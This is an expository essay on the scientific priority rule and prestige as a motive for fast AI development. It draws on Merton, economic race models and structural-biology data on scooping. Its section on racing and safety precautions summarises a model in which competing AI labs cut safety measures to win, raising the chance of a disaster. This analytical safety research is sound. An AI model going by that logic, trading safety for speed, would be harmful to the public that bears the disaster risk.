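# Scientific prestige and priority races as motives of AI researchers

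## Priority, recognition and the question of what drives the pace

In science, nearly all the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. Sociologists and economists call this custom the priority rule. It is at least three centuries old and holds in mathematics and biology as much as in computer science. Credit for many pieces of work adds up to prestige, which here means standing among the people whose judgement a researcher cares about. Researchers say a rival has scooped them when the rival publishes their result first, and a doctoral student who is scooped can lose several years' work.

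The people who build the most capable AI systems mostly trained in universities under this rule, and many still write papers and compete for prizes. They also work for companies that expect to make large profits. Popular accounts usually explain the speed of AI development by the pursuit of these profits. A rival account is that researchers want to be first and might hurry even if nobody stood to profit. The two accounts lead to different forecasts of what a government could achieve by taxing or capping the profits of frontier labs, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability.

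### Recognition as payment

Recognition serves as a reward in science because a published result is almost impossible to sell. Once a mathematician has printed a proof, or an engineer has described a training method, any reader can use it, but the author keeps the acknowledgement of having done it first. Robert K. Merton (1910–2003), the American sociologist whose papers still frame the subject, traced this arrangement to the norms of science. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) defines the "ethos" of science as the values and rules that scientists feel bound by and absorb, to varying degrees, as a professional conscience. Merton listed four norms. Claims should be judged regardless of who makes them (universalism), findings belong to the whole community (communism), scientists should not bend their work to private advantage (disinterestedness), and everyone should test everyone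 else's claims (organised scepticism). Later writers often add originality because the reward system is hard to understand without it, as the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* points out. Under the norms of communism and originality, scientists give their findings to the community in exchange for credit.

In the seventeenth century, many scientists kept their results secret for fear of theft, and the chemist Robert Boyle complained of "philosophical robbery" from manuscripts he had let circulate. According to Merton's *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (1970), Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of the *Philosophical Transactions*, persuaded such scientists to give up secrecy by promising very prompt publication, which put a public date on their claims and so gave them priority. Researchers can now establish priority within days by posting a preprint, a paper put online before peer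 review.

### Merton's argument from priority disputes

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Merton set out his main argument, that scientists fight over priority because they think a rule of their community has been broken. Scientists prize originality above almost everything else, and recognition by peers is their evidence of having achieved it, so any member of the community may resent the withholding of that recognition as an injustice. Such fights are common, and Newton, Descartes, Leibniz, Pascal, Huygens, Faraday, Laplace and Davy all took part in at least one. Merton gave two reasons for doubting that they result from vanity, whether the ordinary kind or a greater vanity among people who take up science. The first was that mild and retiring people got drawn in, such as Henry Cavendish and James Watt in the quarrel over who discovered the composition of water. The second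 was that bystanders did much of the fighting. John Couch Adams, who worked out the position of Neptune at about the same time as Urbain Le Verrier, mostly kept out of the argument while other astronomers carried it on. These bystanders had no claim of their own and could win no fame from the outcome, but they wrote with the moral indignation people show when somebody breaks a rule.

Bystanders' indignation is imperfect evidence of a norm, because bystanders can have stakes of their own. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that group loyalty and sometimes ethnocentrism fed these controversies, and the Neptune quarrel set French astronomers against British ones. Some of the indignation was probably patriotism. But the patriots on both sides must already have agreed that coming first mattered, or they would have had nothing to fight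 over, so their indignation still seems to be evidence of a norm.

Newton's dispute with Leibniz over who invented the calculus shows how far the pressure to establish priority can push a scientist. Newton's manuscripts contain at least twelve versions of a defence of his claim. As president of the Royal Society, he appointed a committee to judge the dispute, filled it with his supporters, directed its work and anonymously wrote the preface to its second published report. Merton attributed this more to the value that science had come to place on originality than to any weakness in Newton. He explained other bad habits in the same way, including secrecy early in a project and premature papers written mainly to support a later claim.

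Scientists learn a second norm, humility, which requires them to insist on how little they have done. Merton argued that people who absorb both conflicting norms become ambivalent, wanting priority but ashamed of wanting it. He observed that when a biographer says a scientist cared nothing for priority, the book tends to describe a priority dispute a few pages later. Ernest Jones, for example, wrote that Sigmund Freud was "never interested in questions of priority", but Merton and his collaborator Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud showed such an interest, including a dream about it.

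Researchers may play down rivalry when they describe their own motives. Merton cites a survey of eminent American scientists in which personal curiosity ranked first as a spur to work and rivalry second. If respondents found rivalry embarrassing, they had a reason to underreport it, so second place is more likely to be too low than too high. The same caution applies when an AI researcher tells an interviewer that they worked only for love of the problem.

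### Multiple discovery, and what "inevitable" leaves out

Scientists need to hurry only if someone else could make the same discovery. In 1961 Merton argued that this is true of every discovery. History records a great many multiple discoveries, which two or more people or teams reach independently at about the same time. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton's claim that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". Many of Cavendish's findings, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. In Merton's theory, a genius speeds up science by doing the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would between them have made the same discoveries later.

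Merton had 264 cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the idea on a database of some 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper replaces the work it built on:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper and none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. D is close to 1 when later authors cite the new paper and stop citing its sources. The team took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and D above 0.2, and treated those that displaced the same most-cited reference as siblings, or versions of a multiple discovery. One example is the work of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results in the 1930s. They report that breakthroughs do come in groups, but the group sizes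 did not fit the Poisson distribution in Merton's model, which is roughly what one would see if independent attempts succeeded at a steady average rate. A few groups were far larger than that model predicts, and the same long tail appeared in Merton's own 264 cases.

Two papers can displace the same earlier work without making the same discovery, and the index cannot show whether the second team had heard of the first. The result is better evidence that researchers crowd into the same research opportunities than that every breakthrough would have happened anyway, but that crowding is enough to make the fear of rivals reasonable.

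Even an inevitable discovery has no fixed date. Li and colleagues write that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen. Merton had argued more specifically in 1963 that nobody knows how many scientists must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time, because historians know about the people who solved it but seldom about those who tried and failed. Suppose, for illustration, that each team working on a problem has an independent 10% chance of solving it in any year. With n teams, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and the average wait in years is one divided by that chance. Ten teams have a 65% chance and wait about a year and a half on average, three teams wait 3.7 years, and a single team waits ten. In all three cases the solution is certain in the long run. Merton concluded that funders who cut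 "wasteful duplication" may delay the discovery itself, and the same reasoning applies if a fall in expected profit leaves fewer teams working on AI.

### Who gets the credit

The first scientist to publish a discovery does not always get the credit. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science*, published in *Science* in January 1968, drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates said repeatedly that famous scientists get more than their share of credit, both for joint papers and when a famous and an unknown scientist make the same discovery independently. Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. One physicist recalled being irritated as a young man when someone famous got the credit for something he had also worked out, and then admitted that he was probably now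 getting credit for other people's ideas. The interviews are some evidence of the effect, since the laureates were admitting to an advantage, but they do not measure its size.

If famous researchers do get most of the credit, unknown ones have less reason to race them, and the desire for priority should be strongest among people and labs that the field already watches. Merton observed that even laureates keep working under rising expectations, because colleagues treat each achievement as a prelude to a greater one. Prizes with a fixed number of places add to the pressure because they leave out some people who deserve them. Merton called this problem "the 41st chair", after the French Academy, which had only forty seats and so excluded Descartes, Pascal and Molière.

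A more basic objection concerns the word "discovery". Gross (1998), in *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?*, argued that a discovery is a judgement scientists make afterwards, rather than a historical event. They make it by reading articles according to shared and mostly unwritten rules about what qualifies. His example is the conflict between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over the brain hormone TRF. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had earlier made a similar point about oxygen. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 but took it for a kind of purified air, and Antoine Lavoisier later understood it as a distinct substance, so the date and author of the discovery depend on whether one counts obtaining the gas or knowing what it is. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, uses a distinction of Kuhn's to examine Nobel Prizes, and warns that confusion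 about what constitutes a discovery may lead to unfair credit and so weaken the reward system.

Gross's objection seriously weakens the counting of multiples. Whether Church and Turing made one discovery or two depends on how finely one describes their work, and broader descriptions yield more multiples. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* says such counting begs the question and recommends looking at individual theorems instead. The objection does much less to weaken Merton's account of the motive, because people can want a favourable verdict however their community reaches it. A later verdict may even give them more to do to secure it, since they can record an early date, name the result, word the claim broadly and line up allies, as Newton did with his committee.

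### Five motives that look alike from outside

Wanting credit is only one reason to work fast on AI, and a researcher can have several reasons at once. To separate them, it helps to ask whether the researcher would be satisfied with a success that stayed secret, and whether they would be satisfied with coming second.

| Motive | What the person wants | Would a secret success do? | Would second place do? |
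|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Recognition from people whose judgement counts | No | Rarely |
| Money | Profit for the company; pay and shares for the researcher | Yes, if it improves a product | Often, since a later product can still sell |
| Curiosity | To know the answer | Yes | Partly, since someone else's answer ends the puzzle |
| Mission | A good outcome for the world, such as a cure or a safe AI system | Yes, if the benefit arrives | Yes, unless the first to arrive does harm |
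| Loyalty | To see one's own firm or country ahead | Sometimes | No |

Prestige and loyalty are the easiest motives to confuse, because both make researchers mind coming second. They differ in whose opinion matters. Merton cites K. E. Clark's study of American psychologists, which found that especially productive researchers were more likely than a comparison group to care about the opinion of outstanding psychologists elsewhere, and less likely to care about that of local colleagues. Such a researcher at an AI company wants admiration from people at rival companies. Prestige and profit usually motivate the same actions, but an observer can tell them apart when the researcher presses to publish a method that the employer would prefer to keep secret.

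Recognition, money and computing power can each lead to the others. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The win made them well known, and in 2013 Google bought the small company they had formed. At Google, Sutskever had far more computing power than a university could offer, and in 2014 he and two colleagues published an influential paper on machine translation, which added to his reputation. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, whose backers were paying in part for that reputation. Merton had described the general pattern in 1968, writing that recognition can lead to larger facilities for further work. A researcher's high salary or famous paper is therefore poor evidence of whether money motivates them.

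### The counterfactual question

Asking how much of the speed of AI work comes from prestige means asking how much later a given capability would arrive if the people, computers and software stayed the same but nobody expected a profit. Holding the computers fixed is artificial, because companies buy them with money that investors put in for profit, but it is useful because it isolates what the researchers themselves would do. A separate and harsher thought experiment lets spending on computers fall too. Someone could reasonably think that prestige would keep researchers working even if nobody built the computers they needed.

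Researchers cannot assign each motive a neat percentage of the pace, because motives can substitute for one another. Suppose a team needs twelve months for a result when both prestige and profit are on offer. It would need thirteen without profit, because its members would still want to be first, and thirteen without prestige, because they would still want the money. With neither, it would need twenty. Someone who tested the removal of only one motive would see a one-month delay and conclude that the motive hardly mattered, even though removing both would add eight months.

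Competition can also change something other than pace and be mistaken for speeding research up. Pace here means how soon a result or capability arrives. Competition can change which problems people choose, drawing them to a fashionable one or scaring them off a crowded one, so that one result comes sooner and another later. It can also change only the date of the announcement. Freud recalled that when he worked alone, his publications could lag far behind his knowledge because he had no priority to defend. Rivals would have made him publish sooner, which is a gain for readers, but his recollection gives no reason to think that he would have known more. Mikhail Lomonosov had already written his paper on electricity when he got the Russian Academy to hold a special meeting so that the paper would not "lose novelty".

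Even when racing makes a researcher work faster, it can make little difference to when the world gets the result. Merton describes a race in potential theory in which Norbert Wiener realised that he had to hurry. He sent off his note one day after his rival, Georges Bouligand, had lodged his own results with the French Academy in a sealed envelope. If Wiener had taken his time and Bouligand had not, mathematicians would still have had the result from Bouligand. Racing brings a result forward only if it speeds up whoever would otherwise have been first, and that depends on how all the competitors behave. Economists build race models to try to work this out.

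A quarrel over credit shows that people care about credit, but not whether caring made them work faster. Newton invented the calculus in his twenties and was still drafting defences of his priority in old age, which must have taken time from other work. The frequency of quarrels also doesn't track the speed of science. Merton and Barber studied discoveries made independently by more than one scientist, and found that 92% of those in their sample from before 1700 were strenuously contested, compared with 72% from the eighteenth century and 33% from the first half of the twentieth. Merton explained the decline by arguing that scientists in crowded fields had come to expect parallel discoveries and were slower to suspect theft. The fights over the 2024 Nobel Prizes for AI-related work and the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, are good evidence of what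 researchers want. Showing whether this motive makes them work faster would require evidence of how they spend their time when they believe a rival is close.

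## How competition for credit turns into speed

Under the priority rule, a team that finishes a week late may get no credit for years of work. Economists have tried to explain why a scientific community would reward its members this way, and their explanation is also the simplest account of how wanting priority could make people work faster.

### Paying for results when nobody can see effort

Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, started from the fact that research is very costly for outsiders to monitor. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, explained why this leads to a prize for the winner alone. When a scientist produces nothing for three years, a university cannot tell whether the cause was laziness or bad luck. If it paid for effort, lazy scientists could claim to have worked hard. If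 it paid a fixed fee for entering a race, they would collect the fee whether or not they found anything. So it has to pay for results. It can't easily pay for second place, as tennis tournaments do, because once the winner has published, a loser can copy the result and claim to have reached it independently.

Few people without private wealth could live on such prizes, so scientists get a fixed wage, traditionally for teaching, which keeps them in research. Additional promotions, awards and recognition for coming first give them a reason to hurry.

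This argument fits a university mathematician better than an AI company. Company managers can see how many hours researchers work and how much computing power they use, but not how good their ideas are. Runners-up are also easier to rank because labs test their models on the same public benchmarks, so a lab that comes second can show how close it was. Researchers gain less by hurrying when second place is better rewarded.

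Rewarding only the winner doesn't always get the most work out of contestants. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, showed that it produces the most total effort when luck varies within modest limits. When extreme luck is common, sharing the prize produces more, presumably because a little more work then rarely changes who comes first. Extreme luck may well be common in breakthrough research.

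### Spreading researchers across methods

Competition for credit also affects which research programmes people work on. The philosopher Michael Strevens defended the priority rule on this ground in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which treats the rule as a way to divide resources among programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

Suppose exactly one of two methods will solve a problem, and everyone gives method A a two-thirds chance of being right. Nine equally able scientists each pick a method. If all the credit goes to whoever finishes first, six will pick A and three B, because each then has a one-in-nine chance of winning and nobody gains by switching. If everyone on the successful method got full credit, all nine would pick A, and there would be a one-third chance that nobody was trying the method that works. The priority rule can therefore lead to an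 earlier discovery without making anyone work longer hours.

Strevens argued that the priority rule is especially suitable where a second success adds little to the first. This holds for a theorem but less so for an AI model, because a second lab with a similar model gives customers a choice and usually a lower price.

Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, objected that in the theory prestige goes automatically to whoever was first, whereas in practice individual scientists credit the person they have heard of. James Sakoda published a computer model of racial segregation one issue before Thomas Schelling published a special case of it in the same journal, but social scientists call it the Schelling model. Nobody had cheated, but Schelling later wrote a book that reached many more readers. In Rubin and Schneider's model, credit builds up among well-connected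 scientists, which can pull researchers away from the best division of labour. In the example above, this could leave method A short of people if a famous scientist were working on it.

### Publishing partial results or hiding them

Most large discoveries come in steps, and a scientist who has finished one step has to decide whether to publish it. In the summer of 1958, the physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out how a laser could function but hadn't built one. They published the theory and applied for a patent. Boyer (2013) recounts in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* that this made them famous and that they got the patent ahead of Gordon Gould, who applied a few months later. Publishing also set off a race among American laboratories and gave their competitors crucial help. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in May 1960.

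Boyer modelled the choice between publishing and hiding intermediate results, using two equally able scientists who must complete a series of steps in order. Publishing a step earns credit but lets the rival catch up. If every step is equally hard and brings equal credit, even a completely selfish scientist does better by publishing each step immediately than by saving everything for the end. With two equally hard steps, hiding the first is better only if the second brings more than (2 − p)/(1 − p) times as much credit, where p is the chance of completing a step in one period. For hard problems, p is small and the threshold is about two. Hiding is also better when the second step is more than about twice as easy as the first.

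The model overstates the disadvantage of publishing, because it assumes that a published paper gives the rival everything the researcher knows. Researchers who develop a method usually keep some practical skill that the paper leaves out.

Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, extended the result to any number of scientists working at different speeds. Multiply the credit for a step by the speed at which a scientist can complete it, and the result is the credit that scientist can expect per unit of time. If this figure never rises from one step to the next, for any of the scientists, then the only equilibrium is for all of them to publish every step at once. (In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.)

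One of Heesen's examples violates the condition. Two equally fast scientists face two steps worth 16 points of credit each, and the second step takes a third as long as the first. If both publish, each expects 16 points. A scientist who hides the first step while the other publishes expects 17, so both hide it, which slows the work and leaves each expecting 16 again. If the first step takes a scientist working alone a year on average, the whole project takes an average of eight months with publication and nine and a half with secrecy.

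Heesen expects the condition to fail where the person who "puts it all together" gets an unusually large share of the credit. This happens with famous problems and in any race where the public remembers only the first system to reach a milestone. Under the model, researchers also have no reason to share things too small to publish, such as raw data or details of a method. A large final prize might therefore make each team work harder but slow the field as a whole, because teams repeat steps that others have already finished in secret.

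Openness can also slow a field down if it leads people to give up. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) model scientists who decide at each stage whether to take part. In one example, the well-equipped Daniela and the less well-equipped Elton both work on a rewarding first stage. Once one of them has published it, Elton's chance of winning the second stage is too small to justify the effort, so he drops out and Daniela finishes alone. By their numbers, the two stages then take 2.44 units of time on average, compared with 2.31 if neither could publish until the end, because both would stay in the race. This small difference goes against the usual assumption that sharing always speeds science up.

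### A worked race between labs

Nothing above establishes how much a bigger prize speeds up research, but a simple model can show what the effect depends on. It resembles the patent-race models that economists have studied since the late 1970s, and its numbers are purely illustrative.

Suppose n identical labs are trying to reach the same result. Each lab chooses a yearly success rate, x. A lab with x = 0.5 and no rivals would take two years on average. Each lab pays c·xᵏ/k a year until one of them wins, where k determines how steeply costs rise with speed. Doubling x makes each year four times as expensive if k = 2, and eight times if k = 3. The winner gets a prize V, which is the sum of profit and prestige, and the losers get nothing. There is no discounting, so a dollar next year is worth as much as a dollar today.

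Let X be the sum of all the labs' rates. The race then lasts 1/X years on average, and lab i wins it with probability xᵢ/X. The lab's expected gain is

Uᵢ = (xᵢV − c·xᵢᵏ/k) / X

Success brings the lab V but ends a race in which it already had a stake worth Uᵢ, so success is really worth V − Uᵢ. The lab should raise its rate until the cost of a little more speed, c·xᵢᵏ⁻¹, equals that amount:

c·xᵢᵏ⁻¹ = V − Uᵢ

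In a symmetric equilibrium all the labs pick the same x, so X = nx and each lab's stake is U = (V − c·xᵏ⁻¹/k)/n. Putting this into the previous equation and multiplying by n gives

n·c·xᵏ⁻¹ = nV − V + c·xᵏ⁻¹/k

and collecting terms gives

xᵏ⁻¹ = (n − 1)V / ((n − 1/k)c)

For two labs with k = 2, a prize of $12 billion and c = $16 billion, the formula gives x = 0.5 for each lab, so the expected wait is one year. Each lab spends $2 billion a year and has an even chance of the prize, for an expected gain of $4 billion. If one lab sped up to 0.6 while its rival stayed at 0.5, it would be more likely to win, but its expected gain would fall to about $3.93 billion. Slowing to 0.4 would cut its expected gain to $3.91 billion.

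The wait is proportional to 1/V when k = 2, and to 1/√V when k = 3. How much the wait grows when profit is removed therefore depends on how much of V was prestige. Every case in the table starts from a wait of one year.

| Prestige as a share of the prize | k | Wait if profit halves | Wait with no profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 1.54 years | 3.3 years |
| 30% | 3 | 1.24 years | 1.83 years |
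| 70% | 2 | 1.18 years | 1.43 years |
| 70% | 3 | 1.08 years | 1.20 years |

If prestige makes up 70% of the prize, a government that confiscated all profit would delay the result by about five months at most. If prestige makes up 30%, the delay could be more than two years. How steeply costs rise with speed matters nearly as much. When extra spending speeds up the work only slightly, a smaller prize causes little delay, whatever share of it is prestige.

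When the runner-up also gets a reward, V in the formula is the difference between the rewards for first and second place, since that is all a lab gains by coming first instead of second. Prestige can be a larger part of that difference than of the winner's total reward, because a late product can still sell while a late discovery earns hardly any credit.

With one lab, the formula gives x = 0, which means that a lab without rivals never finishes. This result is absurd, and it arises because the model leaves out discounting. A real monopolist would want its revenue sooner, and its scientists would want to know the answer before they retired. The model covers only the speed that comes from fear of a rival, and it probably exaggerates how much a smaller prize would slow people down.

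The model errs in the other direction by keeping the number of labs fixed. With the same prize and k = 2, three labs would finish in 0.56 years on average, while two would take one year. Bergstrom and colleagues add a fixed cost of entry and let competitors stay out. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob compete for a prize of 20, while Carol, who has the fewest resources, stays out because she would expect to lose money. Cutting the prize to 18 changes nothing, but cutting it to 16 drives Bob out and raises the expected wait by half. A field of a few large labs might similarly hardly react to a series of small cuts in profit until one lab gave up.

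### Researchers want the credit, but firms choose the spending

The worked example of a race adds profit and prestige together, as if one person received both and paid the costs. In an AI company, shareholders get most of the profit, researchers get most of the prestige, and executives decide how much to spend. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, likewise describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives.

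A researcher's hope of fame benefits the company financially only if it makes the research cheaper or better. It can do that, because people who want credit may accept lower pay or work harder for the same pay. In the model, this lowers the cost c and leaves the prize V unchanged. With k = 2, a 10% cut in c shortens the wait by 10%. Removing profit now has a much larger effect than in the table, because the company's prize falls to zero and it stops racing, however eager its staff are.

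Prestige adds to V directly only when the people who control the money want it for themselves. A founder who would sacrifice $1 billion of the company's profit to be first in effect adds $1 billion to the prize. Outsiders can rarely observe such a preference. Abraham and colleagues report that Sergey Brin, the co-founder of Google, pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks and said this was necessary to win the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily important tasks. This shows that Brin badly wants to win, but not whether he wants the glory, the revenue or the company's survival.

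When researchers' interest in credit conflicts with their employer's interest in patents, the employer usually decides. A group at Bell Laboratories that included John Bardeen and Walter Brattain discovered the point-contact transistor in late December 1947. According to Barba Navaretti and colleagues, Bardeen and Brattain had an interest in publishing quickly to establish their priority, while the laboratory wanted to understand the device better before applying for patents. Bell kept the discovery secret for about seven months. It had good reason to, because perhaps 25 other organisations could have made a transistor just from knowing that one was possible. Bardeen and Brattain did eventually publish, but their interest in credit did not make the discovery public any sooner.

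### When computing power sets the limit

In the model, a lab can also always buy more speed, but a real AI lab may already be running every chip it can get. Suppose the two labs in the example would each like a rate of 0.5, but their chips allow only 0.25. The expected wait is then two years, and doubling the prize would not shorten it. The prize could also fall by half before either lab wanted to slow down. If prestige made up 70% of the prize, removing the profit would leave the wait at two years. If prestige made up 30%, removing the profit would lead each lab to choose a rate of 0.15, and the wait would rise to 3.3 years.

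A fixed computing budget weakens the link between prestige and the pace of research but does not eliminate it. Ambition does not increase the supply of chips, so if researchers all want to run larger experiments, they wait longer for the same machines. They can still speed up research by finding methods that get more out of each chip, and clever results of that kind earn credit among colleagues.

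Investors pay for new chips, so how long the limit lasts depends on profit. A cut in expected profit might therefore have no effect for several months but a large one over several years.

### Racing and safety precautions

A lab that cannot go faster by spending more may still get ahead by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The lower μ is, the more winning depends on taking little precaution rather than on capability.

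A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what the paper calls enmity. When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the equilibrium follows from a short calculation. Cutting precautions by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more than letting a rival win, so the cut gains the team ε·s·e/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The two balance when

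s = μ / (e·n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, two teams and the maximum enmity of 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution. Knowledge makes matters worse. When the two teams with maximum enmity learn their own capabilities, or everybody's, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds.

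The model does not include time, so it shows which team wins and how carelessly, but not how soon. Abraham and colleagues add that it leaves out the incentives behind the teams' investments. *To regulate or not* (2019) used a later model that includes time. It found that if the goal is within reach in the short term, teams that ignore precautions completely are bound to win, while over a longer period some conditions favour encouraging risk-taking. Ordinary science has a milder form of the problem, since races to publish lead to lower-quality work, according to *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

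Credit changes the race described by Armstrong and colleagues mainly through enmity, which is what a team loses by being beaten divided by what it loses in a disaster. This ratio is close to 1 for somebody who wants only credit, because being beaten is nearly as bad for them as a disaster. It falls towards 0 if they mostly want the world to have safe and useful AI, since a rival's success is then nearly as good as their own. Credit also requires publicity, and teams that announce each advance show their rivals how close the race is. In this model, teams are safest when none of them has that information.

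Removing profit from such a race could make it safer or more dangerous. Suppose winning is worth 7 in profit and 3 in prestige, second place is worth nothing, and a disaster would do a further 10 of harm that the team cares about. A team then loses 10 if it is beaten and 20 if there is a disaster, so enmity, the first loss divided by the second, is 0.5. Without profit the losses are 3 and 13, and enmity drops to 0.23. With two teams that know nothing about capabilities and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero.

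Now suppose that the team doesn't care about the harm, and that a runner-up would keep 5 of the 7 in profit. A team that is beaten then loses 5 of the 10 at stake, so enmity is again 0.5. Without the profit, only the prestige is left, and the winner gets all of it. Enmity rises to 1, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. People who expect to live with the consequences of a disaster should be closer to the first case, but only if they believe that a disaster could happen.

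## What racing to publish does to speed and quality

We cannot learn from race models how much faster real scientists work when they fear a rival, or how much they lose by finishing second. Both are hard to measure because teams that lose a race often abandon the project and leave no record of it. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is an exception because its researchers log their progress in a shared archive. They also compete almost purely for credit, because a 2013 Supreme Court decision bars US patents on naturally occurring proteins, and patents on their shapes were rare even before that.

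### What second place costs

Scientists must upload a protein structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before a journal publishes it. The archive hides the structure until publication, usually for two to six months and for a year at most. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the upload and release dates to find teams that had solved the same protein, or a very similar one, without seeing each other's results. They counted it as a race if both teams uploaded their structures before the archive released either one. The team whose structure was released first won. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

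In one race, a team at Leiden University and another at the University of California, Irvine, solved the structure of the same enzyme complex. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden did. Irvine's structure was released in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

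Because the losers had already finished their structures, Hill and Stein could separate the effect of coming second from the effect of doing less work. Winners came from top universities slightly more often than losers did, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the results. Losing a race lowered the chance of publication by 2.6 percentage points, from about 88%, and the chance of appearing in a top-ten journal by 6 points, from 32%. On average, journal rank fell by 0.19 standard deviations. Losers also received 21% fewer citations over five years, but they still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so the races were not winner-take-all.

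Journal editors seem to be responsible for most of the lost citations. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4% once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Losing teams lost no citations if their structures came out within a month of the winner's, but roughly half if they followed about eight months later. Some of the late papers may have been weaker for other reasons, since a discouraged team may take longer to publish.

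The races also provide a measure of the Matthew effect, the extra credit that famous scientists receive. A team with a strong reputation received 65% of the pair's citations when it beat a little-known team, but a little-known team received only 46% when it won, although the structures were of similar technical quality. Winning still raised the little-known team's share from 35% to 46%, and it raised the famous team's share by the same 11 percentage points. So fame shifted credit towards the famous team without obviously weakening the little-known team's reason to race.

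Losing a race also affected scientists' later work. Over the next five years, scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their other papers. Among those with seven years' experience or less, the figure was 34%, and they were also 12% less likely to publish another biomedical paper. After ten years, the differences were smaller and too imprecise to rely on.

Scientists greatly overestimate the harm of being beaten to publication. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and then that a rival had beaten them to publication in *Science*. The table compares their answers with what happened in the archive, across all races and in those most like the imaginary one.

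| | What scientists expected | All projects | Most similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival scoops the project before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing a scooped paper | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

Scientists' own estimates of their chance of losing a race and the size of the loss imply an expected loss of about 16% of a paper's citations, while the record of similar races implies about 1%. Only 9% of the people contacted for the survey replied, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Some respondents may also have counted looser kinds of overlap as scooping. But the gap is large, and the survey asked for predictions rather than how much people would mind losing, so many scientists probably misjudge the risk. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a publication of Northwestern University's business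 school, that scientists think "the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not".

Scientists can hurry because they overestimate how much they would lose by finishing second. In the previous section's model of a race between labs, a lab's speed depends on the difference between the rewards for first and second place. That difference seems nearly three times as large to a scientist who believes that losing reduces a paper's citations by 59% as to one who knows that the reduction is 21%. According to the model's formula, the false belief would shorten the wait for a result by about 65% if costs rise moderately with speed (k = 2) and by about 40% if they rise steeply (k = 3).

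### How much time racing saves

Scientists actually seem to save less time than that. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the full study behind the SIEPR policy brief, Hill and Stein examined 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had solved before. They first estimated how promising each protein had looked before it was solved. They did this by predicting how often other scientists would cite the structure, using facts available beforehand, such as the protein's type, its species and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction was rough and explained only about 18% of the variation in citation rank. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

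They measured speed as the time between the X-ray experiment and the upload, which leaves out the often slow work of growing protein crystals. They measured quality by combining three objective technical measures, including how much detail the experiment captured and how well the finished model fitted data the scientists had set aside as a test. Promising proteins were over 60% more likely to be in a race than unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, and the results were of clearly lower quality.

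Difficulty seems to explain little of the lower quality of work on promising proteins. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each molecule, which is a good guide to difficulty, the quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. Harder proteins should also have taken longer to solve, but the promising ones took less time. When Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same laboratory head, most of the quality gap remained, but the time saved fell to about a month and a half and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that racing lowers quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saves time.

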